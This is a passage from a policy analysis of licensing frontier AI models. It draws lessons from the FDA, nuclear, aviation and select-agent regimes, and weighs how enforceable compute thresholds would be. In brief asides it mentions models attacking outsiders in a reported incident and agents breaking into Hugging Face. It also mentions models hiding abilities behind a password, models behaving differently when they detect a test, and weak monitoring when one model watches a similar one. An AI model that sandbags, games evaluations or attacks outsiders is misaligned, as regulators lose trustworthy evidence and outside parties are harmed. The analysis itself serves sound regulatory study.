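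Even thousands of patients are too few to reveal a rare harm. If a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will miss it about three times in four. The FDA therefore relies on reports after approval, when perhaps a million people are taking the drug. It also orders companies to run further studies, but companies are slow to finish them. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to run such studies five years later, according to a count cited in Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

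The best-known estimate of what all this costs is Peltzman's. American companies introduced 41.5 new chemical entities a year (drugs with a formula never sold before) from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of the drop came from the law, he modelled what companies would have done without it:

$$n_t = k\,(N^*_t - N_{t-1})$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of new drugs in year $t$, $N^*_t$ is the number of formulas that companies want available, and $N_{t-1}$ is the number they already have. Peltzman estimated $N^*_t$ from earlier prescription sales and spending on doctors, and found that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year ($k \approx 0.67$). The model explained 80% of the variation from 1948 to 1962. Extended past 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the amendments. He concluded that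 patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net loss was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Critics replied that something else might have caused the drop. *New Drug Approval* notes that the decline started before the amendments took effect and that a similar one occurred abroad. Peltzman partly answers both points. His model accounts for the early decline, from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The United States also went from 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 to about half as many in 1966–71, which a worldwide decline wouldn't explain. Regulation's *Rx* (1979) found that this "drug lag" persisted. In nine areas of medicine, three to four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and early 1979.

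Still, fifteen years of data are weak support for an eight-year forecast. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. Peltzman's paper also leaves out drug safety, so the 5–10% doesn't count anyone whom the law saved from a harmful drug. His figures are good evidence that the amendments greatly reduced the number of new drugs, and weaker evidence that they made Americans worse off. A Cato Institute essay describes one camp that says the FDA approves drugs too readily and another that says it rejects them too readily, with "no obvious way to decide who is right".

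The more recent *Peltzman Revisited* supports Peltzman on the harm of delay in an emergency, concluding that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The vaccine trials produced results quickly because they enrolled tens of thousands of people and infections were so common, so this finding doesn't mean every review should be fast.

### Reactors

Fear of the atomic bomb led Congress to control nuclear technology before any reactor accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear material and technology. The 1954 version let private companies build and own reactors if they had a licence, which required "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress gave the job of regulating it to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

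A company traditionally needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, much like a development licence followed by a deployment licence. The Shoreham plant on Long Island showed the risk of building before getting permission to operate. Its owner spent over $5 billion on the plant, but after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required evacuation plans, and the local county decided that nobody could safely evacuate Long Island. By the time the NRC granted a full operating licence in 1989, the owner had agreed to close the plant, which never sold power commercially. That same year the NRC introduced a combined licence to settle most safety questions before construction. This approach is harder to copy for AI, because reactor designers know roughly how a reactor will behave before they build it, and AI developers are less able to predict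 how a model will behave before they train it.

Unusually, the NRC has defined "safe enough" in numbers. Under its 1986 policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. An American's yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the limit is about 5 in 10 million. A similar 0.1% limit applies to cancer. Since nobody can observe such small risks directly, the NRC also uses a more practical engineering target of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. With about 95 reactors running, that allows roughly one damaged core a century nationwide.

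Engineers estimate the chance of core damage by following each chain of failures that could lead to it. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, both backup generators fail to start once in 500 attempts, and the crew fails to restore power in time once in 20 such cases. This chain would damage the core once in 200,000 years ($0.05 \times 0.002 \times 0.05 = 0.000005$ a year). The engineers then add up all the chains they can think of. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has goals for this total but doesn't license a reactor on the total alone, partly because it leaves out any chain nobody thought of. At Three Mile Island, for instance, confused operators turned down the emergency cooling.

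A calculation like this for AI would have no inputs comparable to the records engineers have of thousands of diesel generators. Engineers don't know how often a model will attack outsiders, which in the British replays of the Mythos 5 incident depended on whether a note contained the words "DO NOT ATTACK".

American nuclear power has a very good safety record. Three Mile Island, its worst commercial accident, destroyed a reactor but released little radiation, and no member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by a US commercial plant. But the industry also almost stopped building plants. Critics blame the NRC, which kept changing its rules in the 1970s and so forced companies to rebuild half-finished plants while paying interest on them. At 10% interest, a one-year delay costs a company $400 million if it has already spent $4 billion on a plant.

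But the rules explain only part of the increase. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that over half of the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987 came from factors such as the supervision of workers. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia received their combined licence in 2012, about four years after the application, but did not start up until 2023 and 2024. They cost around $35 billion, more than double the original estimate.

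Licensing is probably a bigger obstacle for small companies with new designs. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work to get its small reactor approved. A firm that sells dozens of reactors can recover that cost, but NuScale's first project was cancelled in 2023 because the electricity was too expensive.

Congress and the president have since tried to make the NRC faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut the hourly fees for companies developing advanced reactors and told the NRC to change its mission statement so that its regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, limit the fees it could collect if it was late, and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In December 2025 the NRC's staff completed their safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, about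 18 months after accepting the application. The staff can evidently work faster than they used to. But Trump had also dismissed a commissioner in June, and an agency that speeds up under that kind of pressure may find it harder to refuse a reactor it has doubts about.

### Aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers and airlines wanted federal regulation in the 1920s because crashes were frightening away passengers. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave it to them. Thirty years later two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

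A manufacturer must obtain a type certificate for each new aircraft design. Most of the requirements are very specific. *Certified Safe* quotes one that a twin-engine aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain point after take-off. Another requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds "special conditions" for features that the rules don't anticipate, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them, including one for the stairs between its decks. The manufacturer then shows by tests and analysis that the design meets every requirement, and FAA pilots repeat some of the test flights.

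The most famous requirement is that a system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. They reached this figure by a rough calculation. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred systems that could fail disastrously, so they allowed each system one such failure per billion hours.

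No test flight could confirm that, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the use of backups. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. This calculation is wrong if the failures aren't independent, for instance if ice blocks both sensors. That would be a serious problem for a developer who used one AI model to monitor another, because models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

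The FAA can't check everything itself, so it authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to carry out checks on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people had this role, and a little over 40 FAA employees oversaw them. The FAA needed Boeing's expertise, and the arrangement seemed to work well for years.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can go wrong. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new design, and airlines would have had to retrain their pilots to fly one. Boeing instead presented the MAX as a variant of the 737 that the FAA had certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines and a program called MCAS that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing assumed pilots would correct an MCAS malfunction within seconds, so it didn't treat one as potentially catastrophic, and it let the program rely on one sensor. One of its test pilots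 had taken more than 10 seconds to do so in a simulator. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful, and important FAA officials didn't know. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing had also persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt it from a requirement on crew alerts. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge. This case is the best available warning for AI licensing because it shows how an applicant that knows far more than the regulator can describe a new product as a small change, choose a favourable assumption about how people will react, and upgrade the product after the review. AI developers could do all three, and they change their products much more often than Boeing does.

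None of this makes aircraft licensing a failure. US airlines had only two deaths between 2010 and mid-2024, by *Certified Safe*'s count, with over ten million flights a year. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but that was a problem of air traffic rather than aircraft design. Certification deserves only part of the credit for the safety record. Pilot training also matters, as do investigators who recover flight recorders from each wreck and publish what went wrong. The FAA can also ground a whole fleet, as it did with some 737s after a panel blew out of one in January 2024.

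### Dangerous pathogens

A drug or aircraft licence concerns a product that somebody wants to sell. The United States also restricts who may hold certain germs and toxins at all, including the agents that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland, and the following year Congress introduced rules for transferring such material. In late 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people. Congress then required every laboratory holding a restricted agent to register and everyone with access to pass a background check.

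The Department of Agriculture and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run the scheme, known as the Federal Select Agent Program. They inspect laboratories and approve their security plans, and laboratories need their permission for certain experiments, such as making a listed germ resistant to the drugs that treat it. The FBI checks whether people are barred by law, as fugitives and anyone convicted of a serious crime are. Because the law lists who is barred, officials have little room to refuse a scientist they dislike. The Center for AI Policy's draft bill would give officials much more room to refuse a company, because it would let them score the company's reputation.

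The scheme closely parallels a development licence because it applies before anyone has a product, even if nobody intends to sell one. It also addresses theft and the risk that staff will misuse what they hold, both serious worries for frontier models before release.

However, the scheme can't screen out every dangerous insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters, though a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove it. Ivins kept his access for years after the 2002 law. Registration doesn't prevent carelessness either. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead, and that some had reached laboratories in all 50 states.

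*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined papers on anthrax and Ebola. The number of papers and researchers grew after 2002, helped by generous new funding, but each paper cost two to five times as much in research grants. If licensing made safety research on frontier models that much more expensive, it could weaken the work needed to judge applications.

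The germs are also physical, unlike a model's weights. A laboratory can count its vials to see whether any are missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. This advantage is shrinking even for germs. Canadian researchers assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by mail for about $100,000. The sequence was public, so controlling the remaining samples would not have stopped them.

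### The conditions that approval needs

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and his co-author Ezell ask which features of the drug industry make approval regulation possible there. They find six:

- There is an identifiable product to approve, such as a molecule.
- The regulator knows which firms develop such products.
- Tests can identify the main risks and measure them.
- The regulator can see whether a firm has carried out the required tests.
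- A firm can't easily develop or sell a product in secret.
- The structure of the industry and other institutions, such as the medical profession, support the first five.

Some of these conditions existed before the FDA, and others developed alongside it. Companies register their trials partly because the law requires it, and insurers usually won't pay for a drug that isn't on an approved list. A government could therefore create some of the same conditions for AI. Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for licensing frontier models might not exist yet, but they don't claim that licensing is impossible.

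Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so doctors can pool evidence from thousands of patients, but customers adapt AI models in so many ways that a report of harm at one company may be of little use in judging the risk at another using the same model. Given how Boeing described its changes to the 737 MAX, an agency should also expect AI developers to describe most changes as too minor to need a new approval.

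A failed drug is also fairly safe to store, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, because hardly anyone would steal it. A model that fails its safety tests may still be worth stealing, which is why they, like Anderljung and colleagues, consider requiring developers to get permission before training.

The firms are easier to identify. Only a few companies can afford to train the best models, so a regulator can get to know each of them. But many more companies put the models to use, and they often lack the expertise or access to test them. Cheaper training would also bring in more developers. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may even depend on an oligopoly. If so, licensing AI developers could conflict with keeping the industry open to newcomers.

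The third condition is probably the hardest to meet. Drug reviewers know to look for liver and heart damage, and have decades of data on how often it occurs and what happens next. AI regulators may face both known dangers with unknown probabilities (Knightian uncertainty) and disasters that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare the stress tests that regulators apply to banks with tests in which experts try to make an AI model misbehave. Both examine scenarios that people have already imagined. Before 2008, the stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

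By 2026 there was more to measure, as the British exercises with Mythos 5 and seven other models had shown. But a drug trial is informative because the patients resemble those who will later take the drug, and because the liver doesn't process a drug differently during a trial. Simulated exercises may not resemble real use, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The exercises are much more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon even once, that is enough reason to refuse a licence, even if nobody knows how often it would do so in real use.

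Harm from AI can also spread in a way that harm from most drugs doesn't. A bad medicine injures the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. A model that spreads across computers, or helps someone start an epidemic, could harm people in countries that never approved it. Licensing in one country would then give limited protection unless others had similar rules. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States and later tightened them, so countries don't always compete to have the laxest rules.

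Carpenter and Ezell name two obstacles as the most serious: making firms test properly and obey the restrictions, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They propose starting with lighter rules, such as reporting, and learning from them. The FDA itself began in 1906 with powers to act only after a drug was on sale, and it took another 56 years and two disasters to reach the modern system. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a country copying this gradual approach might not recover from the first AI disaster. Their argument for mild rules now is therefore much stronger if the early accidents are likely to be small, like those of July 2026, than if the first serious accident could be the worst.

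### A scheme modelled on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and takes most of its design from the FAA. It outlines a Federal AI Administration, perhaps in the Department of Energy, that would follow each model through five phases: planning, preparation, training, testing and use. The developer would need the agency's agreement to move from one phase to the next. A board of officials and independent experts would oversee the larger projects.

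Before training, the developer would predict the model's scores on various tests at several points during the run. If the model did much better than predicted, the developer would have to revise its forecasts and might have to tighten security, and in an extreme case the board could halt the run. This is a clever way to regulate a product that doesn't exist yet, because the agency could check whether the developer knows what the model will be able to do without having to know that itself. The developer would also have a reason to forecast honestly, since a forecast that was too low could stop the run and one that was too high would require expensive precautions.

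This may be hard to put into practice. Well-informed forecasters have recently underestimated AI's progress more often than not, and many honest developers would probably miss their targets too. A developer could also set a margin so wide that it could hardly miss. *Certified Safe* would accept wide margins for especially novel models, for which an early warning would be most valuable.

Writing the requirements and planning the experiments while the model trained would save months. Each requirement should be specific and possible to demonstrate, and the list should be complete enough that a model that met it would be ready for release. After training, the agency would have full access to the model and repeat some of the experiments, without telling the developer in advance which ones. An approved model would come with a card stating where and how the developer could use it, and with instructions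 for continued monitoring. Later changes to the model would require new tests, with more tests for more significant changes.

The secret selection of tests is meant to prevent cheating like Volkswagen's. Until 2015, the company fitted a total of 11 million diesel cars with software that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI developer could try something similar. Researchers have shown that a model can hide an ability until someone enters a password, so an agency might test a model that seemed much weaker than the one in use. Keeping the choice of tests secret from the company also wouldn't help much if the model could tell it was being tested.

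*Certified Safe* calls five of the difficulties it identifies "deep", meaning that approval regulation can't succeed without a lot more work on them. They are preventing secret use of unapproved models, writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets them, keeping the compute threshold up to date, and not slowing American developers down. The second and third are close to Carpenter and Ezell's objection about unknown risks. The FAA can list requirements for an airliner because investigators have spent a century finding out why aircraft crash, but an AI agency would have to write much of its list before there were accidents to learn from.

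*Certified Safe* describes the burden on small firms as a shallow problem that subsidies could solve. That seems too optimistic, given what NuScale spent and what a 60-day pause would cost the 40-person firm discussed earlier.

Delays in approval would matter more for AI than for drugs or aircraft. A successful drug usually has years of patent protection left after approval, and an airliner can stay in production for decades. If the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, then by the end of a 10-month review the best new models would handle tasks about seven times as long as the best models could when the review began. Hardly anyone would want to buy the newly approved model. A workable AI licensing review would need to take weeks, and no agency has yet routinely reviewed a new kind of dangerous product that quickly.

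On the other hand, the same speed gives a regulator strong leverage over developers. Drug companies earn most from their newest products and always have others waiting for approval, so they need to keep the FDA's trust. AI companies depend even more on their next model. A company with billions in revenue may barely notice a fine, but a three-month delay to its next release would harm its business.

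### What the AI Now Institute learned from the FDA

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, also looks at drug regulation in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), but it worries more about everyday harm than about catastrophe. The report takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and it calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor.

Its most persuasive lesson is that the FDA produces knowledge as well as safety. Before companies had to submit evidence, people knew little about how drugs worked. The need for approval made companies pay for research, and the FDA publishes much of what they submit. An AI agency could similarly make developers document their training data and tests. But a law could require these documents without requiring a licence, as Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules suggests. Licensing adds a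 strong reason to supply good ones, because a developer that submits a vague report can't release its model.

The AI Now Institute also found that the FDA has much more influence before a drug goes on sale than afterwards, when its attempts to act succeed less often. That supports putting the main check before release. The case would be even stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

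A third lesson is that an agency should ask what good a product does, since it can't weigh risks against unmeasured benefits. The FRONTIER Act would judge a developer's precautions partly by a model's expected benefits. But proof of effectiveness was one of the two main requirements that Congress added in 1962, just before the drop in new drugs, and it would be harder to show for a general-purpose model than for a drug. A drug company can name the disease it wants to treat, while the maker of a general-purpose model would have to show its value for millions of uses, many of which its customers haven't invented yet. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a critical account of the agency, draws attention to "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors give patients an approved drug for a purpose the FDA never reviewed, and nearly all use of a general-purpose model would be off-label in that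 sense.

For this reason the AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval fits particular applications best, such as a program that reads X-rays. It warns that listing every possible harm of an underlying model in advance may be "potentially intractable", and suggests that bank regulators, who look for dangers to the whole financial system, could be a better guide. Christina Montgomery of IBM had similarly urged the Senate to regulate uses of AI. That approach suits biased lending software or unsafe medical advice, but an agency that looked only at finished applications would have had nothing to review before the break-in at Hugging Face.

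The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* notes that the FDA can ban a person from the industry, for instance for falsifying trial records. Patients also have some protection when the agency makes a mistake, because doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it. AI has no equivalent of the prescribing doctor yet. METR and the British institute's testers come closest, but they can't stop a customer from using a model.

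Money is another difference. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration*. The Federal Trade Commission, which does much of the existing enforcement against AI companies, had $430 million in 2023. An AI agency would need far less than the FDA because it would review far fewer products, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff. By one estimate, the FDA funds 65% of its work with fees from the companies it regulates. This saves taxpayers money but creates some risk of regulatory capture.

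The table lists the features that made licensing workable in these industries and how far frontier AI had them in late 2026.

| Feature | Where licensing has relied on it | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same after approval | Drugs; aircraft, except when makers modify them | Mostly missing, because developers and customers keep changing models |
| A few known developers | Reactors and large aircraft | Present for the most capable models, but not for the many firms that adapt them |
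| Known harms with measurable rates | Liver damage from drugs; failures of aircraft parts | Partly present for hacking and help with biological weapons; missing for loss of human control |
| Tests that predict behaviour in use | Drug trials; test flights | Weak, because models often suspect that they are being tested |
| Backups that fail independently | Reactors and aircraft | Doubtful when one model monitors a similar one |
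| Activity that is hard to hide | Building a reactor; selling a drug widely | Present for very large training runs; weak for use inside the developer's company |
| A way to withdraw the product | Drug recalls; grounded aircraft | Present for models on the developer's own computers; missing for open-weight models |
| Review much shorter than the product's useful life | Drugs, reactors and aircraft | Missing, unless an agency can decide within weeks |
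| Clear rules on who may have access | Dangerous pathogens | Missing from US law, but fairly easy to copy |
| Independent professionals who catch mistakes | Doctors, insurers and crash investigators | At an early stage, with a few outside evaluators who depend on companies for access |

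## Check whether a licence could be enforced and whether a milder rule would do

A very large training run is about as hard to hide as a nuclear reactor, so the government could police the biggest AI developers fairly easily today. Policing them helps only while dangerous models need very large training runs. If training one became cheap enough, a licence would restrain mainly the firms that chose to obey it.

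### Why enforcement might fail

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), argues that licensing would be hard to enforce. People who mean harm can ignore the law and train a model anyway, so the government has to find them. They need computing power, so it has to watch data centres, for instance by making them report any customer who uses more than a set amount. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling as chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the government has to watch ever smaller users, with the help of ever more countries. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that enforcement would take "extraordinary powers" and would work for a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to train such a model for anyone to police them.

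They supported this with two figures. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train a program to recognise images to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, then one of the best freely available language models, was trained on only 384 chips in 60 days, which they priced at under $1 million. At the rental prices they quote, those 553,000 or so chip-hours would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so they assumed a price near the bottom of the range, which seems fair for a bulk buyer.

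Since then the cost of training the best model has risen, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability has fallen. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 to put the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That figure leaves out most of the spending on development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. A competitor that learns from the results can skip many of the failed experiments. The Chinese company Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, for $4.6 million, although SiliconANGLE (2025) traces that figure to one unnamed source.

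Open-weight models also show how fast an ability spreads. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for October. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The public tests may understate the gap, since developers of open models can practise on the questions.

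### How long a threshold would hold

Suppose a model dangerous enough to need a licence costs $1 billion to train today. If that cost halved ten times, it would fall to just under $1 million, which many companies, universities and criminal groups could pay.

How long ten halvings take is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) guesses that the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. It also calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The fastest serious estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is that the computation halves every two months. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of advanced AI. A slower estimate, from 2024, is that it halves every 8.4 months.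 Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that estimates differ by a factor of ten. Chips are also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on them buys 49% more performance each year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Years for ten halvings, better methods alone | Years with cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|---|
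| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 10 | 6.3 |
| Slower estimate from 2024 | 2.7-fold | 7 | 5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The best guess is that the $1 billion model will cost $1 million by the summer of 2029. At the pace of image programs from 2012 to 2019, ten halvings would have taken nearly 13 years, so the newer figures make Narayanan and Kapoor's argument stronger than when they wrote it. The pace could also pick up, since AI research done by AI becomes self-accelerating in 49% of cases in Tadepalli's simulations, even with no additional chips.

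A threshold set as a number of operations can fail much sooner than that. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4. If the computation needed to match a given model falls tenfold a year, another developer could match Grok 4 with $10^{26}$ operations about eight months later and stay under the threshold in several of the federal bills. An agency could lower the threshold to keep up, but the licensing rule would then cover many more developers, most of them harmless.

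### Why enforcement might be worth it anyway

Falling costs are a weaker objection to a licence that covers only the most advanced models of the day, because those models still need enormous data centres. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and a site that size would be hard to build in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, saying that a licence for only the most powerful models is "perhaps" more feasible.

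Whether that's enough depends on the danger. With hacking, who is ahead matters most, since defenders who get a model first can use it to fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. This is why AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Biological weapons are different, because a model that could walk a novice through making one in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when such a model would cost $1 million and the licensing rules would be aimed at better ones.

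The halvings may also depend on the leading developers. Others can use distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one and takes little computation. In one early case described by Epoch AI, the copy kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the computation. Some improvements in method also help mainly at a very large scale, which small developers can't reach. If much of the fall in cost comes from imitation, a licence that slowed the leaders would slow their imitators too, and the times in the table would be too short. It's hard to say by how much, because Epoch AI isn't sure that these explanations account for the whole fall.

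A licence that works for only a few years may also be worth its cost. In the starting case used earlier, a licence costs $100 billion over ten years, prevents a fifth of the risk and is justified if the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is above 5%. If it stopped working after three years, with the danger spread evenly over the ten, it would prevent only 6% of the risk, and the chance would have to exceed about 17%. But if Congress also ended the licence after three years, it would cost $30 billion and the threshold would return to 5%. So a short-lived licence can be reasonable, provided that it ends when it stops working and that it prevents harm rather than just delaying it. That means using the time to fix software, stockpile vaccines or find better ways of testing models.

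Narayanan and Kapoor also say that licensing would hurt competition. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this is hard to reconcile with their complaint that licensing can't be enforced, since an unenforceable rule can't shut many competitors out. The exception he allowed is a rule that holds other developers back, but not enough to help. That outcome looks quite likely here. A start-up in California has an address, investors and a contract with a data centre, so it will apply and wait for an answer, while a laboratory in Beijing or a criminal group won't apply. Mowshowitz's point does work against anyone who says that a licence would have no effect at all.

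### What enforcement would involve

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is a good illustration, because it includes the machinery for catching people who don't apply. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, would turn the US government's AI testing institute into an independent regulator with commissioners from both parties. The regulator would issue three licences:

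- Developers would need a **training licence** for any model above $10^{25}$ operations. They'd have to submit plans for managing its risks and for shutting it down.
- Cloud companies and data centres would need a **compute licence** if they could perform more than $10^{17}$ operations a second. They'd have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- Firms that build products on a licensed model would need an **application licence** and would have to declare the product's purpose. Approval would be automatic for products much like existing ones.

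Enforcement would rely mostly on the compute licence. If a chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, as in the earlier example, a site reaches the limit with 250 chips. A site just below it would have to run for more than three years to perform $10^{25}$ operations, so nobody could quickly train a model that needs a licence at a single unlicensed site. But ten such sites working together could do it in under four months, and developers keep publishing better ways to split training between sites. The limit would also cover many universities and ordinary companies that own 250 chips and have no plans to train a frontier model.

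The training licence has a bigger problem, which is that a capable model can fall below its computing limit. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below ControlAI's limit. The model scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, released five months earlier. The original GPT-4 scores 126 but would have needed a licence, because it took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. ControlAI partly deals with this by letting an expert board redefine the thresholds and order shutdowns. It would also ban some abilities in models of any size, including the ability to improve other AI. Counting chips won't reveal a breach of that ban, so inspectors would have to look at what people are running on them.

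The more certain the government wants to be of catching everyone, the more extraordinary these powers become. Banks already verify their customers, and asking large data centres to do the same would be a modest step. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what a government would need if it had to catch everyone. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, is describing an outright ban on training above a threshold, but he thinks slowing or steering AI would take largely the same equipment. The government would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onward, and fit them with devices that prove where they are and what they're doing. It would also restrict research that makes training cheaper, perhaps by keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them about their work.

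Barnett wants governments to be able to stop AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor oppose even a licence, but they agree on how enforcement fails. Barnett expects that compute limits would become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, so he would restrict AI research. The restrictions would have to be in place before the model is trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards, and the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett also says that nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious outsider that every copy of a model has been deleted.

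### Developers abroad

None of this binds a developer in another country. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Beijing-based Moonshot put the full weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face in July. Washington could order Hugging Face to take such a model down and punish American companies that used it, but people elsewhere would keep their copies. Americans would also lose access to useful models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents the same month.

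If foreign developers kept up their present pace, refusing a licence to an American model might keep its abilities from the public for only four to ten months. The public would then probably get them from an open-weight model with weaker safeguards. The delay would be longer if foreign developers rely on distilling American models, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they do.

Supporters of strict control generally accept that it has to be international. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) sets out ControlAI's wider plan, which would cap training worldwide at $10^{24}$ operations and allow only a single multinational laboratory to go higher. Kimi K2.5 is already nearly six times over that cap. Barnett would start with an agreement between the United States and China, and points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites under the START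 treaties despite deep distrust. That is a fair precedent, but missiles are much easier to count than copies of a file. A sponsor who can offer only a national licence should claim only that it would control American companies and whoever rents their data centres.

### What the milder rules would catch

A legislature could get some of the same protection without giving an agency the power to refuse licences. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, considering whether the technology exists to comply with each and whether the government could run it. The paper finds problems with all four. Disclosure rules may require information that nobody can collect. Registration may sort models by features that have little to do with risk. Auditing works but is expensive, and auditors have to stay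 independent of the firms they check. Licensing needs a safety standard that makes sense for every possible use of a model, and an agency able to supervise and enforce it.

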